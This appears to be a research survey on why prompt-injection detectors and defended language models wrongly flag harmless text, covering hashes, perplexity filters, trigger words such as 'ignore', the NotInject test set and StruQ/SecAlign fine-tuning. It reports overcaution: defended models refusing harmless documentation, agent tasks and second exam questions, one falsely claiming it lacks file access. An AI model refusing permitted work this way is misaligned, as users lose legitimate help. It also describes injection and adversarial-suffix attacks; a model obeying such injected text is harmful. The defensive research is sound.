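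A hash won't trigger the filter if it ignores decoded text that makes no sense, but a filter that treats anything that might be encoded as suspicious will flag programmers constantly. A software project typically has a lock file, which lists the exact version of every library it uses, often with a hash for each, so a coding agent may read hundreds of hashes while fixing a single error.

Readable decoded text can also be harmless, because security projects store attack phrases as test data. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) searched GitHub for injection phrases and found that 12 of the 123 passages it examined were tests of sanitisers and injection detectors.

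Yang and colleagues made one of the few recent measurements of errors from encoded text. They ran their filter on 1,500 harmless skill files from public repositories and 150 malicious ones that researchers had written. Its patterns alone flagged 406 of the harmless files, or 27.1%. The complete system instead sends the text around a match, up to 500 characters on each side, to a language model that classifies the file as dangerous or safe. This reduced false positives to an average of 17, or 1.13%, but also lowered the share of malicious files caught from 90% to about 77%.

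About 13 of the 17 remaining errors involved harmless Base64 in code examples and API documentation. The strings matched a pattern for encoded payloads, and the language model confirmed the flag when nothing nearby made their purpose clear. Three runs on the same files gave 7, 24 and 20 false positives, with only about seven files flagged every time. The filter could therefore reject a borderline skill one day and accept it unchanged the next.

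Yang and colleagues suggest blocking severe cases outright and holding milder ones for review. Under that policy, only about three of the 17 errors were severe enough to be blocked. Their counts show where the errors came from, but not how often a harmless file containing Base64 triggers the filter. Zero-width characters were also one reason the filter missed attacks, so the counts don't show that decoding solves the problem of hidden text.

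### How tokenisation changes the text

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a guard model receives it. A common word is usually one token, but an unfamiliar string becomes many short ones. A SHA-256 hash can take several dozen tokens, more than most sentences. Some tokenisers replace every character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so the model receives the same token for a rare but legitimate letter as for a suspicious symbol.

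An invisible character inside a word can change every token in it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper about Google's models, tests a defence that uses this effect by inserting a special token after every eight characters of a retrieved e-mail. The paper concludes that the defence works mainly by breaking up the attack's usual tokens, while the main model can still summarise the e-mail. A misplaced soft hyphen breaks up tokens in a similar way by accident, and can make an ordinary word resemble the fragments in deliberately obscured text.

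Tokenisation also affects how many times a filter checks a document. Many small guard models can process at most 512 tokens at once. Meta's Prompt Guard, a prompt-injection detector, divides longer texts into segments of that size. If the operator uses the highest segment score for the whole document, a long document has more chances of being falsely flagged.

Suppose a lock file contains 300 hashes of 40 tokens each, for a total of 12,000 tokens, or 24 segments. If each segment has a 0.5% chance of a false flag, the formula for a session of requests gives a chance of about 11% for the whole file. But the segments are so alike that a real detector would more likely pass nearly all lock files or flag nearly all of them.

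*Confidently Wrong* (2026) provides some evidence that meaningless text can raise a detector's score. Surrounding a mildly worded injected instruction with an ordinary document lowered one detector's score, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it. Prompt Guard 2 gave scores near zero whatever the surrounding text. Every text contained a real injection, so the experiment does not measure false positives, but a detector that reacts to nonsense may also react to a harmless hash.

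### Code, tables and structured data

Researchers have published few tests of guard models on harmless text that only looks concealed. Separate results for hashes, keys or invisible characters are especially hard to find. The evidence is better for mark-up and structured data, which also contain many symbols and few complete sentences.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on harmless material, including README files, which introduce software projects. PIGuard, a 2025 detector, flagged 24.6% of the README passages. The flagged passages were full of HTML tables, links and badges (small images that show a project's status) rather than instructions. When Liu removed the mark-up but kept the words, the rate fell to 5.6%, so most of PIGuard's errors on these files came from formatting. ProtectAI v2's rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. Liu excluded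 two other detectors from the comparison because they flagged every harmless README passage.

False positives can be worse on the structured data that agents' tools return. One simulated banking tool returned a short record whose only message was "Password updated," and PIGuard gave it a score of 1.00, the highest possible. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, and 66.9% in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. It flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, so an operator who tested it only on prose would have missed the problem.

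AgentDojo presents its data in YAML, a format in which a label, called a key, precedes each value. On a mix of harmless and injected outputs, removing the keys lowered PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and left the share of attacks caught almost unchanged. Sheltron, a detector from 2026, accepts a marker for the source of a text. Changing that marker from "other" to "tool result" lowered its false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

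Structured text does not always cause false positives. Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.6% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and none of those from τ-bench. Liu's explanation is that detectors do well on text whose form resembles their training examples. Removing keys also does not make a weak detector good. PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo attacks with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. Both test environments use invented data, so the rates will differ in real services, where tool outputs are longer and messier.

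### Perplexity

Some filters don't look for any particular kind of text. They measure how improbable a text is and flag whatever seems too strange. The usual measure is perplexity, which a program calculates with a language model. For each token, the model gives a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log probability per token. For a text of t tokens,

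perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

with the sum running over all t tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens each time.

In an invented example, a sentence has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and the writer adds a hash of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001.

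| Text | Calculation with powers of ten | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | (8 × 1) / 8 = 1 | 10 |
| Sentence and hash | (8 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 12 = 2 | 100 |
| Hash alone | (4 × 4) / 4 = 4 | 10,000 |

The hash makes up a third of the tokens but raises the perplexity of the whole text tenfold.

A whole-text filter calculates one perplexity value for the entire prompt. With a threshold of 1,000, it passes the sentence with the hash but flags the hash alone. If the sentence had 92 ordinary tokens instead of eight, adding the hash would raise the perplexity only from 10 to about 13. Whole-text filters are therefore most likely to wrongly flag very short prompts, such as a hash that a developer pastes to ask what it is.

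A windowed filter divides the text into short runs of tokens and flags the prompt if any run exceeds the threshold. With windows of four tokens, the hash in the twelve-token example fills the third window, scores 10,000 and triggers a flag. The filter can therefore detect a few improbable tokens even in a long text, whether they come from an attack or a harmless serial number. Unless the windows overlap, the result also depends on where they begin. If the writer adds two ordinary tokens before the hash and two after it, the hash is split evenly between two windows. Each window scores about 316, so the filter passes the prompt.

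Perplexity also has little to do with meaning, and a typing error can raise it far more than reversing the opinion in a sentence does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with three short sentences. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137, "This film is bad" about 237, and the misspelled "This film is goodd" about 1,045.

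### False positives from perplexity filters

Interest in these filters grew in 2023 because of a new kind of jailbreak. An optimisation program searched for a string of tokens that would make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. These strings, called adversarial suffixes, looked like gibberish and had very high perplexity.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters, one that checked the whole text and one that checked it in windows of ten tokens. They used five chat models to calculate the perplexity. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so that only the added gibberish would trigger the filter. Both filters caught nearly every attack. The researchers then ran them on ordinary instructions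 from AlpacaEval, a public test set for chat models.

Averaged across models, the whole-text filter flagged 6.3% of these harmless instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. Jain and colleagues describe this as about one in ten and call it untenable to drop so many legitimate queries. The rate depended heavily on which model calculated the perplexity. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the instructions with ChatGLM but 16.2% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues saw more promise in sending unusual prompts on to other defences than in rejecting them.

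In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) looked more closely at which harmless texts have high perplexity. They used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 machine-generated attacks and some 175,000 ordinary prompts and passages from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These prompts tended to be single words or short phrases, particularly ones containing code, mathematics, irregular symbols, misspelled English or words from other languages. The best single threshold was about 1,000, which the misspelled film review would just have exceeded.

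The calculation returned no number for one-word replies such as "yes", "thanks" and "continue". These replies make sense in a conversation, but a filter that reads each message separately has no earlier tokens from which to predict them.

Alon and Kamfonas then trained a small classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Adversarial suffixes make prompts long, whereas many of the strangest harmless prompts were very short, so length helped to separate them. The classifier scored 94.2% on a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate, with more weight on the latter, compared with 87.2% for the best simple threshold they tested. They report that it resolved the false positives, but their ordinary prompts may not have included many long, strange ones. A pasted error log with twenty hashes is both long and improbable, the combination the classifier learned to associate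 with attacks. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test data, because they read like normal prose.

Later results depend on the kind of harmless text tested. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports tests on e-mails, some containing machine-generated gibberish. With windows of 20 tokens, the filter caught 81% of these attacks without flagging any harmless e-mail, and about 90% at a false positive rate of 1% or less. These rates are far better than those from 2023, but most e-mails are fluent prose. The paper warns that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity and could cause many false positives, and that a single threshold may not suit every subject.

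Attackers have also stopped relying on gibberish. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examines attacks in which a language model writes the malicious text. In a collection of financial passages, average perplexity was 20.1 for the harmless ones and 11.4 for the attacks. A randomly chosen attack had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen harmless passage only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An ordinary perplexity filter would miss all of these attacks and would flag legitimate financial writing before any of them. According to the paper, reversing the filter to flag unusually fluent text would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. In collections of general questions, the perplexities of harmless text and attacks overlapped heavily.

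*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes judging individual tokens instead of whole texts. This could show a developer which part of a prompt triggered the filter, and the service could ask the user about only that part. A harmless hash would still be hard to predict, because good hashes are designed to look random.

Some developers now offer these filters as an option. One open-source agent's documentation describes a "perplexity filter" that needs very little compute because it uses no language model and predicts only the type of each character, such as letter, digit or punctuation mark, from the type before it. The filter examines the last 72 characters of a message, where an adversarial suffix would be, and skips messages shorter than 40 characters, which should spare one-word replies. The developers leave it off by default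 and advise operators to raise the threshold if false positives appear.

Another of its settings limits punctuation and similar symbols to 25%. Browsers often copy a link to a Persian page in encoded form, which turns each letter into two percent signs and four hexadecimal digits. A third of the characters are then percent signs, so a Persian speaker who ends a question with such a link could exceed the limit without typing any punctuation.

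## Trigger words: how trained classifiers learn the wrong cue

A string rule matches words that its developer chose, whereas a trained classifier learns from labelled examples whatever separates the attacks from the harmless texts. If most of the attacks contain "ignore" and few of the harmless texts do, the classifier can get most labels right by reacting to that word. It may then flag a programmer's question about whether she can ignore a warning in her code.

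### A word that predicts the label

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The loss does not depend on whether the classifier labelled a text correctly because of one word or because it recognised what the writer was trying to do. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a surface feature that stands in for intent. A trigger word is a word that is common in attacks and raises the chance of a flag even in harmless text.

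Suppose a developer has 1,000 training texts, half of them attacks:

| | Contains "ignore" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless texts | 10 | 490 |

A classifier that flags every text containing "ignore" classifies 940 of the 1,000 texts correctly. Its false positive rate is only 2%, but it is wrong about every harmless text that contains the word. At a software company's help desk, where perhaps a fifth of harmless messages contain "ignore", the same classifier would have a false positive rate of about 20%.

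Li and colleagues express the danger in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a text drawn at random from the table, the uncertainty about its label is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Finding out whether the text contains "ignore" removes about 0.69 bits. With φ(x) for a surface feature of a text x, and z for its label, a classifier can rely on the shortcut when

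I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

In plain words, the surface feature reveals much more about the label than the writer's intent does.

This condition makes better sense if "intent" means only as much of it as the classifier can work out from the text. Taken literally, the condition can hardly be met, because if the people who labelled the texts judged intent correctly, intent settles the label and removes the whole bit of uncertainty, and no word can remove more. A classifier can detect "ignore" from a token or two, but to recognise an attack it may need the whole message and information about what the service is for. Li and colleagues similarly explain in their discussion that training favours cues that are easy to detect as well as predictive. They add that the usual training data contain few harmless texts that look like attacks, so training hardly penalises a classifier for flagging them.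 In the table, flagging the ten harmless texts with "ignore" lowers the classifier's accuracy by just one percentage point.

A small change in the training data can make the problem worse, as Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard*. They trained a prompt-injection detector on 20 public collections, then added 435 machine-written attacks in formats that were rare in those collections, such as spreadsheets, web pages and log files. The retrained detector caught 76.0% of test attacks, up from 70.2%, and its false positive rate on ordinary text fell from 21.5% to 18.6%. But on harmless sentences with trigger words, the false positive rate rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. A developer who tested the detector only on attacks and ordinary text would have seen only improvement. Li and Liu did not isolate the cause, but one likely reason is that every added text was an attack, with no harmless files in the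 same formats to balance them.

### Identity terms and XSTest

The problem is older than chat assistants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier trained to detect abusive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", because those words were disproportionately common in the abusive comments in its training data. People could therefore trigger the filter by mentioning their own identity. The researchers reduced the bias by adding harmless text containing these words to the training data.

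Röttger and colleagues found similar mistakes in the refusals of chat models and published a test set, *XSTest* (2023), to measure them. It has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe questions, without which a model that answered every question would get a perfect score.

### How NotInject measures over-defence

Prompt-injection detectors also tend to flag harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks. Li and Liu call this tendency over-defence, and they built a test set called NotInject to measure it.

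They began by counting the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and ranked the words in each by frequency. For each word w they then calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless collection and R_m its rank in the attacks. A word that came 3,000th in the harmless collection and 40th in the attacks would have a difference of 2,960. The words with the largest differences became candidates.

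Some candidate words had no real connection to attacks, so Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, screen the list. Three people with security expertise then rated each remaining word from 1 to 5 for how often it appears in attacks, and words with an average above 3 stayed on the list. GPT-4o-mini used 113 trigger words to write 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word each, a third with two and a third with three. A language model checked the sentences for attacks, and Li and Liu reviewed them by hand.

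Every flag on NotInject is a false positive. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99.1% of the sentences, a Deepset detector flagged 94.7%, ProtectAI v2 flagged 43.4%, and Lakera Guard, a commercial service, flagged 12.4%.

These rates measure how sensitive a detector is to trigger words, not how often it would err in practice, because a model wrote the sentences to specification and few people put three attack words into one short request. Li and Liu also caution that the set may not represent specialised fields such as healthcare and finance, where over-defence could be worse.

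Li and Liu examined ProtectAI v2's attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each token, for one harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code. The detector classified the question as an injection, and the weight on "ignore" was extremely high. This fits the shortcut explanation but does not prove it, because, as *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) points out, attention weights do not reveal which tokens change the verdict. A more direct test is to remove "ignore" and see whether the detector still flags the sentence.

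Li and Liu retrained their own detector, InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard), on harmless sentences containing words it had wrongly learned to flag. It then flagged 12.7% of NotInject. Liu's README tests showed that this retraining did not stop it from reacting to formatting.

### StruQ and SecAlign

A detector has to decide whether a text contains an attack. Two other defences, StruQ and SecAlign, instead train the main model further (fine-tune it) to ignore instructions that arrive in the wrong place.

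*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces prompt injection to an old design mistake, using one channel for both commands and data. Telephone exchanges once responded to a 2,600-hertz tone on the same line that carried callers' voices, so people could make free calls by playing that tone into the handset. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Language models have the same weakness because they receive the developer's instruction and any data as a single text.

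With StruQ, the application submits the instruction and the data separately. A program called the front end joins them with separators made of tokens reserved for that purpose. It also deletes any parts of those separators that appear in the data, so an attacker can't fake a boundary.

The model still has to learn what the boundary means. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data. If the developer asks whether an e-mail is trying to sell something, and the e-mail ends with an order to output "no", the model should answer the question and ignore the order. After fine-tuning, every hand-written attack they tried on two open models, Llama and Mistral, succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that uses optimisation to search for an effective string still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

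SecAlign trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one desirable and one undesirable. The training raises the probability of the desirable reply relative to the undesirable one, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the contents of a file that contains an order to delete everything. In the undesirable reply, the model carries out the order, while in the desirable one it says that it can't execute instructions from a file and that the file seems to contain an attack.

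Whether a model learns to disregard an instruction or to refuse matters for false positives. StruQ trains the model to finish the developer's task, whatever else the data contain. In Li and Zhao's example, SecAlign rewards something close to a refusal, which a model could learn to repeat whenever a text resembles an attack. Li and colleagues treat both methods as training on texts labelled harmless or attack, to encourage rejection. Their account of shortcuts therefore fits a detector better than it fits StruQ as Chen and colleagues describe it.

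### Removing the trigger words

Li and colleagues ran five detectors on two sets of harmless text: nearly 4,000 ordinary prompts from two public collections, and the 113 NotInject sentences that each contain three trigger words. They then deleted the trigger words and ran the detectors on those sentences again. Besides the detectors already mentioned, they tested one from FMOPS, which was trained on the same public examples as Deepset's. The table gives the share of texts each detector flagged.

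| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Sentences with trigger words | Same sentences without them | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% | 30.1 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% | 10.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% | 9.8 |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 0.9 |

Trigger words may not explain all of the difference between the first two columns, because the prompts in the two sets also differ in topic, length and style, and a model wrote all the NotInject sentences. Deleting the trigger words is a cleaner test because the rest of each sentence stays the same.

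The two comparisons give largely similar results for ProtectAI v2. Its flag rate was 40.1 percentage points higher for the trigger-word sentences than for the ordinary prompts, and deleting the trigger words removed three quarters of that difference. Lakera Guard had a larger difference, 49.4 points, but deleting the words removed only about a fifth of it. It still flagged nearly half of the sentences without their trigger words. Something else about the sentences, such as their technical subjects or odd, machine-written phrasing, must have caused most of its errors.

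Prompt Guard 2 shows the opposite pattern. It made few mistakes, but nearly all of them depended on trigger words. Deleting those words reduced its false positives from about 13 sentences to two. Comparing the two sets hardly shows this effect, because the rates differ by only 4.1 points, which could easily be chance with 113 sentences.

Deepset's fall of 0.9 points amounts to a single sentence. It already flagged about two thirds of ordinary prompts as attacks, so trigger words could not make it much worse. The small fall doesn't mean it understands the intent behind the words.

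The deletion test can also mislead, because removing "ignore" from a question about ignoring a warning leaves a broken sentence with a different meaning, and a detector might react to those changes. A researcher could check for this by deleting an equal number of ordinary words from the same sentences. Li and colleagues describe a related control, in which they insert a random technical term of similar length instead of a trigger word. They report that these terms did not raise the refusal rate as trigger words did, but they give no figures for them.

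These rates also call for caution because Li and Liu tested several of the same detectors on the same 113 sentences in 2024 and got some different results. Their figure for ProtectAI v2, 54.0%, almost exactly matches the later one, but their figure for Lakera Guard was 20.4%, compared with 58.5% in the later test. A commercial service can change between tests, but the rates also differ for Deepset (96.5% in 2024) and FMOPS (93.8% in 2024), which anyone can download and run. The two groups may have used different versions or settings, and neither paper explains the difference.

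### A smaller effect in the fine-tuned models

Li and colleagues write that inserting one trigger token raises refusals by 40 to 50% in both detectors and fine-tuned models. Their own results don't support this. Only ProtectAI v2 and Lakera Guard show increases of that size, measured in percentage points, and the sentences contained three trigger words. The rates for the fine-tuned models are much lower:

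| Model | Ordinary prompts | Sentences with trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Mistral, no defence | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Llama 3 with SecAlign had the largest increase, 15.9 points. Mistral with SecAlign flagged none of the trigger-word sentences, fewer than undefended Mistral did. The undefended models also flagged trigger-word sentences more often than ordinary prompts, so fine-tuning can't account for the whole increase in the other fine-tuned models.

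The paper's table is easy to misread because the paper calculates the increases in two ways. For detectors, it compares the rate on trigger-word sentences with the same detector's rate on ordinary prompts. For fine-tuned models, it compares the rate on trigger-word sentences with the undefended model's rate on the same sentences. StruQ's increase on Llama 3 is 5.3 points by the second calculation but 11.7 by the first.

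Li and colleagues showed these models each sentence, asked whether it was a prompt injection, and counted "yes" as a refusal, although this is not a refusal in the usual sense. In the question, they told the models to adopt a strong security mindset and warned that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to carry out a task despite injected instructions, not to answer questions about them. The results therefore show how fine-tuning affected the models' judgement of suspicious sentences, but give little evidence about whether the models would answer a user's harmless request.

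### Security terms alongside trigger words

Li and Zhao tested how fine-tuned models respond to actual requests. Their harmless samples are 61 pieces of technical documentation containing trigger words. Thirty cover general topics, such as ignoring whitespace when comparing two versions of a file. The other 31 also contain security terms, as in instructions for bypassing certificate checks on a developer's own test system.

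| Model | Refused, general (of 30) | Refused, security (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 (70.0%) | 22 (71.0%) |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 (3.3%) | 14 (45.2%) |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 (6.7%) | 20 (64.5%) |

StruQ's refusals hardly depended on the subject. The SecAlign models seldom refused a general sample but often refused one that combined a trigger word with security terms. For example, they would explain how to override a timeout setting but not how to bypass a certificate check. Li and Zhao conclude that SecAlign replaced a shortcut based on single words with one based on combinations of words.

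Li and Zhao's choice of samples weakens this conclusion. They define their harmless samples as prompts that an undefended model completes and a defended model refuses. This guarantees the undefended models a false positive rate of 0% on this set, and it makes the defended models' rates much higher than they would be on ordinary documentation. The selection could also exaggerate the contrast between the two groups. If most of the general samples were included because StruQ refused them, and most of the security samples because SecAlign did, SecAlign would appear to react to security terms even if it didn't. They do not report which model's refusal qualified each sample.

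Li and Zhao's version of StruQ marks instructions with XML tags, whereas the original by Chen and colleagues uses reserved tokens and a front end that filters the data. The 70% refusal rate may therefore not apply to the original.

The same paper gives a false positive rate of 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, Meta's version of the method for Llama 3.1. This figure can't come from the 61 samples, because a single error among them would be 1.6%. It more likely comes from a set of 500 harmless prompts that Li and Zhao used elsewhere, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to Meta's training and how much to easier prompts.

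In a separate test, Li and Zhao gave Meta SecAlign 97 harmless agent tasks and marked all tool outputs as untrusted. In about a quarter of the tasks, the outputs contained trigger phrases, including orders to ignore the previous task. The model never refused because of these phrases, and it completed 89.7% of all 97 tasks, slightly more than an undefended Llama 3. A model can therefore ignore suspicious words and still carry out the user's request, which was the aim of StruQ.

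Trigger words also can't explain every refusal by the other SecAlign models. When Li and Zhao ran Llama 3 with SecAlign on the same 97 tasks, it refused 47.4% of them at the first step, before it had received any tool output. The trigger phrases they had added to the tool outputs therefore couldn't have caused these refusals. In one case, a user asked the model to find a quarterly report, and it replied that it couldn't access files, although the developer's instructions listed tools for accessing them.

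### One, two and three trigger words

If a detector relies on trigger words, it should produce more false positives on sentences that contain more of them. NotInject has equal numbers of sentences with one, two and three trigger words. In the table, the rates for ProtectAI v2, Lakera Guard and InjecGuard come from Li and Liu, and the others from Lek and colleagues.

| Guard model | Main purpose | One word | Two words | Three words |
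|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | injection | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% |
| Lakera Guard | injection | 9.7% | 7.1% | 20.4% |
| InjecGuard | injection | 8.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% |
| Granite Guardian | unsafe content | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | unsafe content | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | unsafe content | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard | unsafe content | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the false positive rates rise with the number of trigger words, but some reflect only a few false positives. Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four sentences, and WildGuard's 2.7% is three. Among the models that detect unsafe content, only Granite Guardian shows a clear trend, going from two false positives to six and then twelve.

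The sentences' topics also change with the number of trigger words. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions increase from 16 to 41. A detector that reacted to technical topics and not to trigger words could show the same trend. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to add trigger words one at a time to the same sentence.

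LLaDA-Guard is the model that Lek and colleagues developed, and they designed it to avoid shortcuts. Most guard models read a text and produce a single verdict, and training rewards them only for getting that verdict right. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the tokens and estimates how likely they are, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score is

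s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and it flags the text if the score is above zero. Tokens throughout the text contribute to the score, so one alarming word should have less influence on the result.

Lek and colleagues cite LLaDA-Guard's zero false positives on NotInject as evidence that it doesn't simply react to suspicious words. But NotInject tests words that can trigger injection detectors, such as "ignore". LLaDA-Guard was trained on examples of violence, hate speech and other unsafe content, where "ignore" may be no more common than in ordinary text, so its training probably didn't teach it to flag the word. Unsafe content and injected instructions can each appear without the other. Li and Liu therefore put all 450 XSTest questions, including the 200 unsafe ones, among the harmless examples for their injection detector.

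A guard model that never flagged anything would also have no false positives on NotInject. Both research groups found that Llama Guard 3, another model for unsafe content, flagged just one of the 339 sentences, but it caught only 28.3% of the real injection attacks in Li and Liu's tests. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model for unsafe content, also had no false positives on NotInject, though it doesn't use LLaDA-Guard's scoring method. Lek and colleagues do not report how many injection attacks LLaDA-Guard catches, so we can conclude very little from its perfect score on NotInject.

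PHTest is a fairer test for these models. Its prompts are harmless but contain words associated with unsafe content, as in a question about how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12.1% of them, compared with 19.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard model, 23.0% for WildGuard and 72.1% for the smaller of two Granite Guardian models. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5.2%. The largest ShieldGemma model flagged the fewest, 2.0%, but it was a poor filter, because on sets that mix safe and unsafe text its average F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 35.7%, compared with 84.9% for LLaDA-Guard.

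LLaDA-Guard thus offers a better balance than most of its competitors, but it is less clear that its scoring method is the reason. Lek and colleagues compared that method with a direct verdict from the same trained model. On XSTest, whose safe questions contain misleading words, the scoring method raised the F1 score only from 88.6% to 88.8%. They did not report this comparison for PHTest or NotInject.

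Researchers fed XSTest prompts to several guard models, a tenth of each prompt at a time, and recorded how the estimated probability of harm changed. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from a low estimate to near certainty when a short fragment appeared, such as a mention of credit card details. LLaDA-Guard's estimate rose more gradually. A jump partway through a prompt isn't necessarily a mistake, because half a question about someone's credit card does look suspicious. It becomes a false positive if the model still flags the prompt after the rest of the text reveals that the card belongs to a fictional character.

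## Position, layout and unfamiliar topics

Attacks in a training set often share features besides wording, such as their position in the prompt, layout or topic. A model can learn to reject any text with one of these features. There is good evidence that this happens with position. The results for layout and topic are more mixed, and many of them concern missed attacks rather than false positives.

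### Why a model may ignore whatever comes last

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the simulated attacks that StruQ and SecAlign use to train a model. The developer asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data consist of the word "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The model should give the recipe and ignore the yoga question.

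SecAlign's training attacks always come at the end of the data, so the model could learn to ignore any instruction in the data, as intended, or to ignore whichever instruction comes last. Both rules fit every training example, so the loss is the same for both. But the second rule would also make the model ignore a trusted request that comes last, such as a user's message that follows the developer's standing instructions.

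The developers put the attacks at the end of the data because, according to *SecAlign* (2024), that is where undefended models most often follow injected instructions. In the same tests, StruQ and SecAlign protected a model better against attacks at the end than at the start, so the defended models had learned something about position.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested how the position of attacks in training data affects a model's handling of harmless requests. They trained a large Llama model twice, once with every attack at the end and once with about half of them at the start, and gave both versions agent tasks from AgentDojo. When a user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the version trained only with attacks at the end returned an empty reply. That version completed 15.5% of the harmless tasks, compared with 84.5% for the other. On MMLU,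 a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 82.1%, compared with 85.9% for the other version and 86.3% for the undefended model. Varying the position reduced security only slightly, as attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time instead of never.

Position was not the only cause of the failures on agent tasks. A third version was also trained on attacks in both positions, but an older OpenAI model wrote the replies in its training data instead of the Llama model itself. It matched the better version on MMLU but completed only 15.5% of the AgentDojo tasks.

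Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found a related shortcut at the other end of the prompt. They trained a model to obey the developer's instructions and treat the user's text only as data, but it learned to obey whatever was closest to the beginning. When they put a few harmless general sentences before the developer's main instruction, the model's success rate in resisting one kind of attack fell from 100% to below 50%. These errors are false negatives, but they also happen because the model confuses where a text is with who wrote it.

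Another of their experiments produced wrongful refusals. The developer's instructions told GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to refuse certain requests, and a later sentence told it to drop those limits and give users what they asked for. When that sentence came from the developer, who had the authority to lift the limits, the original model still refused 74% of the requests. A version fine-tuned against prompt injection refused 99.2%, compared with 99.8% when the sentence came from a user, so it reacted to the sentence almost regardless of who wrote it.

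### Two exam questions in one prompt

In January 2026, Li and colleagues published a test of position that uses only harmless questions. They randomly paired questions from the same exam, put each pair in one prompt and scored the two answers separately. Besides MMLU, they used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, and AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

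| Model | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14.0% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6.0% | 74.0% |

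The table gives the share of questions each model refused. Every defended model refused the second question far more often than the first. The questions were paired at random, so their content can't explain the difference. A single overall rate, such as 48% for Llama 3 with StruQ on MMLU, would have hidden this difference because it doesn't reflect the refusal rate at either position.

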